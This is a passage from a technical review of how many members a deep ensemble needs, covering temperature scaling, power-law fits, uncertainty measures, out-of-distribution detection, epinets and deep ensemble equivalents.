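Temperature scaling lowers a single VGG's NLL from 1.64 to 1.11. Without scaling, an ensemble needs four members to do better than that. The curves with and without scaling level off at almost the same NLL, so the unscaled curve overstates the benefit of ensembling. Its total gain is 0.83, but a single network can get 0.53 of that by tuning one parameter, the temperature. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise note in their survey that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

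Lobacheva and colleagues also fitted the curve at a range of fixed temperatures. As the temperature rises, b generally shrinks, because the members become less overconfident and averaging them corrects less. The exponent also moves closer to −1. A likely reason is that the NLL levels off late because of the tiny probabilities that confidently wrong members give to the correct class, and a high temperature raises those probabilities.

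The best temperature changes with M before settling at a fixed value. Even for an extrapolated infinite ensemble, it can be above or below 1, depending on the dataset and architecture, and it is higher for larger networks. A temperature tuned on one member may therefore be wrong for the ensemble, whatever its size.

It also matters whether the temperature comes before or after averaging. Take the earlier pair of members that give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, and apply a temperature of 3:

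| Order | Average NLL of the two members | NLL of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first, then averaging | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| Averaging first, then temperature | 0.444 | 0.530 |

Applying the temperature before averaging changes the members' probabilities to 0.82 and 0.50, and the ensemble beats its average member as usual. Applying it after averaging lowers the averaged probability from 0.745, which is already much less confident than 0.99, to 0.59. The ensemble then does worse than its average member.

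Lobacheva and colleagues attribute the cases where the NLL rises with M to a negative b. If the temperature is applied before averaging the members' predictions, b is always positive. Applying it after averaging can make b negative at high temperatures, because the formula for b then contains negative terms that can outweigh the positive ones. This second order also produced a few irregular calibrated curves that no power law can describe, so they apply the temperature before averaging in all their fits, which also gives slightly better scores in most cases.

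### A pilot with six networks

Lobacheva and colleagues tested whether a few networks can predict the rest of the curve. They took six networks of each width, measured the calibrated NLL for M = 1 to 4 and extrapolated. The steps below follow their method and also compare the benefits of adding members with the resources required.

1. Train six networks from different seeds and save their logits on held-out examples. All six can later join the final ensemble.
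2. Form every possible ensemble of one, two, three and four members. There are 6, 15, 20 and 15 of them.
3. For each size, tune one temperature, apply it before averaging, and take the mean NLL over all ensembles of that size.
4. Fit a, b and c to the four means.
5. Calculate the predicted gain from increasing the ensemble from M to N members, which is b · (M^a − N^a).
6. Compare that gain with the cost of the extra members and with the variation between seeds.
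7. After training any further members, compare the new score with the prediction and repeat the fit.

Lobacheva and colleagues used only ensembles with no members in common, which gives six single networks, three pairs, two triples and one ensemble of four. Using every subset requires no extra training, and it makes the curve smoother because, by Mattei and Garreau's leave-one-out argument, the mean over all subsets never rises with M at a fixed temperature.

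The fit in step 4 normally needs an optimiser, but three points allow a calculation by hand. Let y₁, y₂ and y₄ be the mean NLL for one, two and four members. Doubling M multiplies the remaining gap by the same factor r each time, so

r = (y₂ − y₄)/(y₁ − y₂), a = log₂ r, b = (y₁ − y₂)/(1 − r), c = y₁ − b

The ImageNet figures from 2017 can serve as a test, although they are uncalibrated. With y₁ = 0.959, y₂ = 0.867 and y₄ = 0.818, the factor r is 0.533, which gives a = −0.91, b = 0.197 and c = 0.762. The predicted NLL for ten members is 0.786, close to the measured 0.789.

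The asymptote is less certain than the prediction for ten members. If y₄ had been 0.820 instead of 0.818, the estimated asymptote would have risen from 0.762 to 0.771, while the prediction for M = 10 would have risen only from 0.786 to 0.791. A pilot is therefore more useful for comparing ensembles of, say, five and ten members than for finding the size that captures 95% of an unlimited ensemble's gain.

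Using six networks per width, Lobacheva and colleagues predicted the NLL with errors 10 to 100 times smaller than the NLL itself. On CIFAR-100, the errors for ensembles of eight or more reached about 0.04 for VGG and 0.02 for WideResNet. When they averaged the starting points over all the networks they had trained, the errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the NLL, so most of the error comes from the small pilot, not the power law.

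These errors are small relative to the NLL, but so are the gains from adding members. For the standard VGG, the total calibrated gain is 0.11 beyond four members and 0.06 beyond ten. The gain beyond four members can still be estimated usefully with an error of 0.01, but an error of 0.04 would make it impossible to choose between ten members and twenty, which differ by only 0.02.

Adding members one at a time until the score stops improving is simpler but works badly, because random variation between seeds soon hides the gain. Adding a member to an ensemble of M moves each predicted probability by the difference between the new prediction and the old average, divided by M + 1. The random change in the score therefore shrinks roughly as 1/M, while the expected gain shrinks roughly as 1/M². With enough members, an addition that helps on average will often make the measured score worse.

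In one experiment in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained networks to predict a property of molecules. Over ten runs, the NLL averaged 0.833 for a single network, with a standard deviation of 0.021, and 0.803 for an ensemble of five, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If the gap shrinks as 1/M, a sixth member lowers the NLL by about 0.001 on average. That is less than half the standard deviation between ensembles of five, so it is too small to detect by training a single ensemble of each size.

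On the hardware Lobacheva and colleagues used, a standard VGG took about an hour to train and a standard WideResNet about five and a half hours. Training a pilot of six therefore takes about 6 GPU-hours for the VGG or 33 for the WideResNet, and most of that time isn't wasted if the networks go into the final ensemble. For the VGG on CIFAR-100, increasing the ensemble from six members to 22 would take another 16 hours and lower the calibrated NLL from 0.88 to 0.83. That is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct class by about 1.05 on a typical image. Each prediction would then need 22 forward passes instead of six, and for a widely used classifier this repeated computation matters far more than the training time.

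### Settings tuned for one network may not suit an ensemble

The pilot measures the curve for one training recipe, which users commonly choose by tuning a single network. But an ensemble's loss is the average loss of its members minus their spread, so a setting that makes each member slightly worse can still improve the ensemble if it increases the spread by more. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) measured how much this matters for weight decay, temperature and early stopping.

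The experiments used four tasks: images (CIFAR-10), chemical compounds represented as graphs (NCI1), a large table of forest cover data (Covertype) and news articles (AG News). The ensembles had four members for the first two tasks and eight for the other two.

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and a weaker penalty lets each network fit the training data more closely. On three of the four tasks, the best value became smaller as the ensemble grew. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared ensembles that used the best value for a single network with ensembles that used the best value for the whole ensemble:

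| Task | Best weight decay, single network | Best weight decay, ensemble | Ensemble NLL, first setting | Ensemble NLL, second setting | Ensemble error, first setting | Ensemble error, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00075 | 0.00056 | 0.129 | 0.127 | 4.09% | 4.12% |
| NCI1 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 0.443 | 0.435 | 19.22% | 18.47% |
| Covertype | 0.000056 | 0.000018 | 0.084 | 0.083 | 3.31% | 3.16% |
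| AG News | 0.000056 | 0.000056 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 7.55% | 7.55% |

The improvements are small, and finding them takes a lot of training. A search over ten values with an ensemble of four means training 40 networks. Unlike a larger ensemble, however, the search adds no compute at inference. Since the second member usually brings the largest gain, Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest that pairs of networks could replace the full ensemble during tuning.

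Changing the early stopping rule gave a clearer result and added almost no overhead. Usually, each network stops training when its own validation loss no longer improves. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead trained all members side by side and stopped them together when the ensemble's loss no longer improved. This consistently lowered both the NLL and the error rate of the ensemble. The members trained for longer, and their individual NLL was generally worse than that of networks stopped individually. Stopping each member at its own best point therefore gave up some of the benefit of averaging.

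Tuning one shared temperature on the ensemble worked better than tuning a separate temperature for each member. On CIFAR-10, individual tuning improved the calibration of the single networks but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature often helped only modestly, and on NCI1 it could harm calibration. It gave no significant benefit once the members had stopped training together.

Tuning members jointly requires examples that none of them has trained on, but holding out too many leaves less data for training. For temperature scaling, holding out 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best. If a small dataset requires a larger share, each member can hold out two portions of the data, one in common with each of two neighbouring members. The user can then validate each pair of neighbours on the portion they both held out, while the rest of the ensemble still trains on it.

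The six pilot networks should therefore use the settings intended for the final ensemble. If the user later weakens the weight decay or trains for longer, b and c may both change, and the old fit no longer applies.

### Tabular data, molecules and climate

**Tabular data.** Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared one network with five on small regression datasets. With five, the NLL fell from 2.55 to 2.41 on Boston house prices, from 3.22 to 3.06 on concrete strength and from 2.87 to 2.83 on a protein dataset, but it did not improve on data from a naval propulsion plant. The first two differences are no larger than the variation between random splits of the data, so they are weak evidence about whether a sixth member would help.

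In the same experiments, five members were far too few when each network predicted only a single number, because the ensemble's variance then came entirely from disagreement between members. On the Boston data, the NLL was 17.3 with five of these networks and 10.6 with ten, both much worse than the 2.55 of a single network that predicts its own variance. Five predictions often happen to lie close together, and the ensemble then assigns almost no probability to the true value. More members reduce that risk, but their disagreement still leaves out the noise in the data, so an ensemble that seems to need dozens of members may instead need an output layer that also predicts variance.

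Ovadia and colleagues compared a single network with an ensemble of ten on a larger tabular dataset. They trained the networks to predict ad clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, then randomly replaced some of the categories in the test data. The median NLL across the altered test sets was 0.79 for the single network and 0.55 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling on the original data raised the single network's NLL slightly, to 0.83.

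**Molecules and other graphs.** Vieira and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which repeatedly update each node's features by combining them with its neighbours' features. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms. The table gives the mean NLL over ten runs for six of their eight datasets.

| Dataset | Task | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | classify nodes | 0.929 | 0.929 |
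| Tolokers2 | classify nodes | 0.371 | 0.367 |
| MolHIV | classify molecules | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Artnetviews | predict a number for each node | 0.993 | 0.958 |
| Chameleon | predict a number for each node | 0.868 | 0.749 |
| QM9 (5% of the data) | predict a property of molecules | 0.833 | 0.803 |

On the classification tasks, the ensemble raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% in well-known image experiments. Ensembles of ten showed nearly the same trends as ensembles of five. These curves level off early because there is little to gain. If the gap shrinks as 1/M, an unlimited ensemble on QM9 would lower the NLL by only about another 0.008 compared with five members.

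Vieira and colleagues attribute the small gains to members that make nearly the same predictions. The members' weights differ, since a network with their average weights generally did worse than a single member. Separate training runs had found different modes that compute similar functions. A theoretical bound in the paper connects this similarity to the way graph networks smooth predictions across neighbouring nodes.

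In predicting traffic speeds on a road network, five members lowered the NLL only from 2.51 to 2.39. Making the same prediction for every input scored better, at 1.37. The networks were badly overconfident and agreed with one another, so averaging them did little to reduce their overconfidence.

Models of atomic energies and forces often use shallow ensembles, which need less compute because their members share most of their weights. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) measures the NLL for sizes from 4 to 64 and recommends the smallest ensemble at which the score stops changing. When training covers only the energies, extra members add so little compute that their number hardly matters. Including the forces makes training much slower and limits the ensemble's size. On barium titanate, the uncertainty estimates were occasionally miscalibrated even with 64 members. The members are not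 independent networks, so these counts do not apply to deep ensembles.

In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño and La Niña, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. Each network used three months of simulated ocean and wind data to predict which of four temperature categories each of the next 24 months would fall into. Accuracy, NLL and Brier score improved as members were added, up to about 10 to 20, and then levelled off.

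They trained one such ensemble on simulated data from 1850 to 1949, one on data up to 2024 and one on data up to 2098. The members disagreed most when they had the least training data, and averaging them helped more in that case. Averaging also helped more when the networks predicted later decades of a warming scenario, as conditions in the Pacific moved away from those in the training data. The number of members worth training can therefore depend on how far into the future the model will be used.

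For forecasts up to about three months ahead, each ensemble was more accurate than its best member but had a worse NLL. McAfee and Barnes explain that the members were already well calibrated, and averaging them increased accuracy without increasing confidence, which left the ensemble underconfident. Temperature scaling the ensemble's predictions effectively corrected this without adding members.

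## When disagreement between members is the quantity wanted

The log-likelihood depends only on the members' average prediction, but some decisions depend on how much the members disagree about a particular input. Five members often bring the average close to the value it would have with many more, but they give only a rough estimate of the disagreement, because the spread of a distribution is hard to estimate from five samples.

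### Variance and mutual information

The simplest measure is the variance between members. For one class, it is the mean squared distance of the members' probabilities from their average p̄:

variance = (1/M) · [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²]

For a classifier one adds this up over the classes, and for regression the same formula applies to the predicted values.

The other common measure is mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the entropy split described by Thuy and Benoit. With H for entropy,

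mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) · [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)]

Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this measure of disagreement also equals the members' average Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one distribution is from another) from the ensemble's prediction. It is therefore zero only when all members predict the same distribution.

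Variance and mutual information can rank inputs differently. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, the same as if they gave 0.8 and 1.0. But the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 bits for the second, because the same difference in probability raises mutual information more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Jain and Bates derive an approximation for large datasets in which mutual information depends on both the noise in the labels and the variance of the predictions.

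Disagreement has three main uses:

- **Abstaining.** The system passes the inputs with the most disagreement to a person or a slower method. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) study networks that replace costly simulations of airflow and car crashes. Engineers can use the disagreement to decide which designs need a full simulation.
- **Flagging unfamiliar inputs.** Disagreement can serve as a score for separating out-of-distribution data from familiar inputs.
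- **Choosing data to label.** Mutual information estimates how much a new label would reduce the uncertainty about the model. Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, requests labels for the inputs where it is highest. Inputs whose uncertainty is purely aleatoric score zero.

None of these uses works for errors that all members share. Tangsali and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily produce high disagreement, and the biased ensemble of Jiménez and colleagues had low disagreement exactly where its predictions were wrong.

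### M members show (M − 1)/M of the variance

Suppose that one member's probability for a class has mean μ and variance v over random seeds. The formula above measures distances from p̄ instead of μ, and p̄ lies closer to the members because it is their own average. The sum of squared distances from p̄ equals the sum of squared distances from μ minus M(p̄ − μ)². The expected values of these two terms are Mv and v, since p̄ has variance v/M. Dividing by M gives

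E[variance between M members] = v − v/M = v · (M − 1)/M

The variance computed from two members is therefore half of the full variance on average, and from five members it is 80%, the same shares as in the Brier law. Multiplying the computed variance by M/(M − 1), or dividing by M − 1 instead of M in the original formula, removes the bias.

Both versions of the variance formula are in current use. Tangsali and colleagues divide by the number of samples minus one for dropout predictions. Chavare (2026) divides by the full number in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, for both an ensemble of ten networks and 50 dropout passes, then draws bands of two standard deviations around the predicted movement of a bumper. Dividing by the full number makes the ensemble's bands about 5% too narrow and the dropout bands 1% too narrow, so a small part of any difference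 in their calibration comes from the formula.

The correction multiplies every input's variance by the same factor, so it does not change which inputs the members disagree on most. It matters when a user sets a fixed threshold, compares ensembles of different sizes or turns the variance into an interval.

For mutual information the correction is only approximate. The average entropy of the members has no bias, but the entropy of their average prediction is too low on average when M is small. If members differ only slightly, the mutual information estimate is again low by a fraction close to 1/M. Suppose instead that each member predicts a single class with certainty, with a 10% chance that it is B and a 90% chance that it is A. The full mutual information is 0.47 bits, but two members show 38% of it on average and five show 67%. With five members, there is a 59% chance that none predicts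 B and the measured disagreement is zero. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that small ensembles miss the less likely predictions, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular.

### The variance estimate for a single input is noisy

After the correction, the estimate is right on average but can still be far off for a particular input. If the members' predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of

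√(2/(M − 1))

The table's last column gives the chance that the estimates rank two inputs in the wrong order when one has twice the true variance of the other, assuming the estimates are independent.

| M | Variance shown before correction | Standard error after correction | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 141% | 39% |
| 5 | 80% | 71% | 26% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 16% |
| 20 | 95% | 32% | 7% |
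| 50 | 98% | 20% | 1% |

Reducing the standard error to 10% would take 201 members. Tangsali and colleagues make the same point about engineering models, where large networks limit users to small ensembles and so make the variance estimate unstable.

Intervals are also less reliable with few members. With five members and the corrected variance, a sixth member's prediction would fall within two standard deviations of the average only 86% of the time, compared with 95% if the true mean and variance were known.

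The number of members needed to estimate disagreement depends on how the estimate will be used. Average disagreement over thousands of inputs can be estimated more precisely than disagreement on one input, because some of the errors cancel. Five members may therefore be enough to tell that one dataset causes more disagreement than another, but too few to decide which of two patients a doctor should see first.

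### Detection of unfamiliar inputs by ensemble size

Detection experiments usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

*Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) scores the same ensembles on log-likelihood and on detecting unfamiliar images, so the two can be compared directly. The networks were trained to classify CIFAR-100 images, then tested on recognising photographs of scenes (LSUN) and house numbers (SVHN) as unfamiliar. In the table, "disagreement" is mutual information and "total" is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

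| M | NLL on CIFAR-100 | LSUN, disagreement | LSUN, total | SVHN, disagreement | SVHN, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 79.2% | 82.9% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 80.3% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| 20 | 0.68 | 80.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 86.6% |

Increasing the ensemble from five to twenty members raised the AUROC of disagreement on LSUN, and 65% of that gain came by ten members. The corresponding share for the NLL was 62%, so the two levelled off at about the same rate. Total uncertainty levelled off sooner, with 91% of its gain by ten members. On SVHN, larger ensembles did not improve detection. The differences are small and come from one ensemble of each size, so the exact shares are uncertain.

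This experiment tested whether disagreement had performed poorly because five members were too few. Disagreement remained worse than total uncertainty at every ensemble size, which suggests that the problem was the measure itself. More passes did not improve dropout's disagreement either. On randomly cropped LSUN images, its AUROC fell from 63.0% with five passes to 60.9% with twenty.

Gains after five members were similarly small in other experiments. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to detect CIFAR-100 images. The AUROC was 89.4% with five members, 90.1% with ten, 90.4% with fifteen and 90.6% with twenty. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), ensembles trained on CIFAR-100 gained almost nothing beyond five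 members. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the AUROC rose from 84.7% with two members to 85.8% with five and 86.1% with nine.

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports results for small ensembles of ImageNet classifiers, which used the highest class probability to detect photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. One network reached 87.5%, two reached 88.6%, three 89.0% and four 89.1%. The second member provided most of the gain, as it does for the log-likelihood.

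These curves flatten early even though estimates for single inputs are so noisy. One reason is that disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs often differs by much more than the factor of two in the ranking example, so detecting unfamiliar inputs does not require a precise estimate. In ensembles of five that Wang and colleagues trained with a modified loss, average disagreement was more than six times as high on CIFAR-100 images as on familiar images.

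### Changing the measure can help more than adding members

Wang and colleagues also tested a measure based on the range of the members' predictions. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, then calculates the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that a probability distribution within those limits can have. With five ordinary members, this measure detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 90.4%, the same as mutual information with fifteen. But the calculation took 124 seconds on a set of test images that the five networks processed in two seconds.

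A range also keeps widening as members are added. In the ensembles with the modified loss, the average range on familiar images rose 65%, from 0.198 with five members to 0.327 with twenty, whereas the variance would rise by only 19%. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) cannot correct the range's growth, so a threshold chosen for five members has to be chosen again for twenty.

On larger images, disagreement between members can be worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks and tested them on nine unfamiliar datasets, from natural photographs to images of human tissue. The table shows the average AUROC.

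| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | not available | 83.5% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 86.0% | 88.2% |
| Average entropy of the members | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Energy, averaged over the members | 88.6% | 90.2% |

Energy is a score calculated from the logits. A single network using this score did better than five networks using any of the entropy-based scores, and averaging energy over five networks did best.

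Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor result for mutual information to the members' own uncertainty. Members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident, and on most unfamiliar images every member was unsure. The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because a trained network makes confident predictions on them, and mutual information did best there. They suggest that ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs well because the members make different detection errors, and averaging their scores corrects some of these errors. Abe and colleagues also question whether disagreement is a special signal, because they found that it tracks the gain from a larger model. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes how disagreement can collapse in large models.

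The best ensemble for detecting unfamiliar inputs may also differ from the best one for log-likelihood. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) replaces each member with a distribution over weights around it. With ten or twenty members, these ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs better than plain deep ensembles but had a worse log-likelihood on familiar data.

Wang and colleagues tested abstention on microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contained tumours. The test images came from hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the training data. The classifier rejected the images with the most disagreement first, which should have raised accuracy on the rest. As it rejected more images, accuracy rose with their own method but fell with a rival method that predicts probability ranges directly. They ran this test only with five members, so it does not show how many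 members abstention needs. The detection curves are an uncertain guide to that number, because separating correct from incorrect answers on similar images may require finer distinctions than detection does.

### Predictions for several inputs at once

Disagreement also determines how an ensemble's predictions for different inputs depend on one another. Suppose that two drawings each show either a rabbit or a duck, and that three ensembles of two members each give the following probabilities of a rabbit:

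| Ensemble | Member 1, both drawings | Member 2, both drawings | Average for each drawing | Probability of two rabbits | Log loss if both are rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

All three ensembles assign each drawing a 0.5 probability of being a rabbit. To predict whether both are rabbits, each member multiplies its probabilities for the two drawings, and the ensemble averages the products. For B, this gives (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 = 0.41. If the first drawing turns out to be a rabbit, B's probability for the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82, while A's stays at 0.5 and C's falls to 0.18.

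The ordinary log-likelihood cannot distinguish these ensembles, because it averages over the members separately for each input. The note *Evaluating model ensembles* describes a regression version of ensemble C whose members together predict well at each of two points but wrongly imply that the values there are negatively correlated.

Joint predictions matter when a decision depends on several outcomes. Choosing which images to label, for example, depends on whether one image's label would settle others. Aerodynamic drag similarly adds up forces over a whole car body, so errors in the same direction accumulate and opposing errors cancel. Tangsali and colleagues therefore warn against combining the variances at separate points as if the errors there were independent. Each member can instead predict the whole field and its drag, and the variance between those drag values includes the correlations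 between points.

Good joint predictions can take many more members. Suppose each member has a 50% chance of being right about an image, independently for each image. In an ensemble of five, the chance that at least one member is right about a given image is 97%. The chance that at least one member is right about every image in a set falls to 76% for two images and 15% for five.

### The epinet

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) introduced the epinet, a small network that attaches to a trained base network and produces joint predictions with less compute. They prove that a model with a low log loss on single inputs can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a low enough joint log loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

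1. The base network processes the input x once and produces its usual logits, μ(x). The epinet also receives the base network's last hidden layer, φ(x).
2. The user draws a random vector z, called the epistemic index, from a Gaussian distribution. In the ImageNet experiments z had 30 dimensions.
3. The epinet calculates a correction from φ(x) and z, and the final logits are μ(x) plus this correction.
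4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with new values of z gives different predictions, much like the members of an ensemble. For a joint prediction, each z stays the same across all the inputs.

The correction is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed, randomly initialised part called the prior network. The prior network makes predictions vary with z before any training. The trainable part learns to cancel this variation where the data determine the answer, and the remaining variation represents epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model, the method approaches exact Bayesian regression as the dimension of z increases.

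"Epistemic Neural Networks" compares a ResNet with an epinet to ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members, formed from 100 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The ResNet with an epinet had a much lower joint log loss than the ensemble of 100, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members. On single images, the epinet hardly changed the accuracy or log loss of its base network, so it can't replace an ensemble when the aim is a better average prediction.

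Training the epinet also takes little compute. The base network's weights stayed fixed, and the epinet trained for 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for a ResNet. The main results averaged predictions over 1,000 values of z, but the base network had to run only once for each image. The extra calculations came to less than 50% of the network's computation, and hardware can often run them in parallel. Joint predictions continued to improve with more than 1,000 values of z.

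The size of the advantage depends partly on the test. Labels of randomly chosen images are almost independent, so Osband and colleagues built each batch of ten by drawing repeatedly from two images. Copies of an image share a label, so the test rewards a model that treats its uncertainty about that image as something one label would resolve. Because a model could exploit exact copies, they repeated the test with randomly cropped and flipped versions. The epinet still won by a wide margin, as it did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, its results were sensitive to the scale of the prior network and worsened quickly when that scale was too large.

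Some other methods also did well. One that learns how much noise to add to the logits for each input came close to the 100-member ensemble on joint log loss. Dropout with ten forward passes did worse than an ensemble that used similar compute at inference.

These results seem to conflict with the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, which concludes that separately trained full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates because they reach different modes. The epinet has a single base network and so reaches only one mode. However, the survey rates methods on calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, while the epinet's lead over 100 networks is in joint log loss.

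Later work has applied epinets to choosing data and actions. *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes experiments in which an epinet lowered BERT's joint log loss and the number of labels needed to reach a given performance. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) uses epinets to decide which uncertain recommendations to try. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) also describes epinets as useful for this kind of exploration, with much less computation than ensembles.

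## How many ensemble members a single-model approximation is worth

Single-model approximations such as dropout sampling and SWAG also average predictions, so their log-likelihood levels off as the number of samples grows, usually at a worse value than a deep ensemble's. Each method can be scored by the size of the deep ensemble that matches its log-likelihood, which is easier to interpret than a difference in log-likelihood.

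### The deep ensemble equivalent

For a method that averages k forward passes, Ashukha and colleagues define the deep ensemble equivalent as

DEE(k) = the smallest M ≥ 1 for which CLL_ensemble(M) ≥ CLL_method(k)

where CLL is the mean calibrated log-likelihood. They measure the ensemble's CLL at whole numbers of members and draw straight lines between these points, so the score can be a fraction.

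Suppose that a single network has a CLL of −0.30, an ensemble of two has −0.25 and an ensemble of three has −0.23. A method that reaches −0.24 with 20 samples scores halfway between the ensembles of two and three, so its DEE is 2.5. If the ensemble scores have a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds, shifting the ensemble curve up or down by that amount gives a DEE range of 2.25 to 2.75.

A method that does worse than a single network still scores 1 on this scale, so a score of 1.0 doesn't show whether the method matched a single network or did worse. At high scores the ensemble curve is nearly flat, so tiny differences in log-likelihood become large differences in the number of members. On the fitted curve for VGG on CIFAR-100, an improvement of 0.007 raises the score from 50 to 100, but would raise a single network's score only from 1 to 1.06. In one of Ashukha and colleagues' settings,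 an ensemble of 100 scored 86 because 86 members had done as well.

### Scores on CIFAR and ImageNet

Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 copies each of VGG16, two ResNets (110 and 164 layers) and a WideResNet on both CIFAR datasets, and 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They compared these ensembles with seven other methods, using up to 100 samples on CIFAR and 50 on ImageNet. The table gives the DEE at the largest number of samples for five of the nine settings.

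| Method | VGG, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 33.8 | 100 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical sampling | 10.5 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 18.8 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
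| Dropout sampling | 1.1 | 1.4 | – | 1.5 | – |
| K-FAC Laplace | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Snapshot ensembles and cyclical sampling, which move between modes, usually score highest, and on CIFAR their scores keep rising almost in proportion to the number of samples. SWAG and fast geometric ensembling collect weights around one mode and are mostly worth between two and six members. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference are worth between one and three members, even with 100 samples. Ashukha and colleagues found the same order when they based the score on measures other than the log-likelihood.

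The standard VGG is trained with dropout. On CIFAR-10, averaging 100 prediction passes with dropout on gave a calibrated NLL of 0.223, the same as one pass with dropout off. After temperature scaling, conventional networks also matched dropout, Laplace and variational inference in most of the ResNet and WideResNet experiments.

Snapshot ensembles reached a score of 100 on WideResNet with only about 70 samples, but this probably reflects the deep ensemble they were compared with more than the snapshots themselves. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that the deep ensemble's members were undertrained in this setting and might have benefited from longer training or a different learning-rate schedule. They attribute the snapshot ensembles' low score on ImageNet to a poor choice of schedule for the snapshots.

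On ImageNet, the calibrated NLL was 0.938 for a single network and 0.788 for an ensemble of 50. With 50 samples, snapshot ensembles achieved 72% of that reduction, fast geometric ensembling 23%, variational inference 12% and K-FAC Laplace 3%. An ensemble of five independent networks achieved 77%.

### Several crops of the same image

Practitioners have long used test-time augmentation, which averages a network's predictions over several cropped or mirrored copies of an image and needs no extra training or storage. Ashukha and colleagues tried it with the deep ensemble and every other method. The table shows the calibrated NLL on ImageNet with the usual centre crop and with a new random crop for each pass.

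| Method | Centre crop, 5 passes | 10 passes | 50 passes | Random crops, 5 passes | 10 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Variational inference | 0.927 | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 0.948 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.906 | 0.855 | 0.809 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.739 |

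One network with 50 random crops did as well as an ensemble of ten networks that used only the centre crop. Adding variational inference to the random crops did not improve the result, and adding a Laplace approximation made it slightly worse. An approximate posterior should therefore have to beat an ordinary network that uses the same number of crops, not just one that uses a single crop.

Random crops also improved the deep ensemble, but only with enough members. With five members, they worsened the NLL from 0.823 to 0.855, probably because a severe crop can remove much of the object and five predictions are too few to average out the resulting errors.

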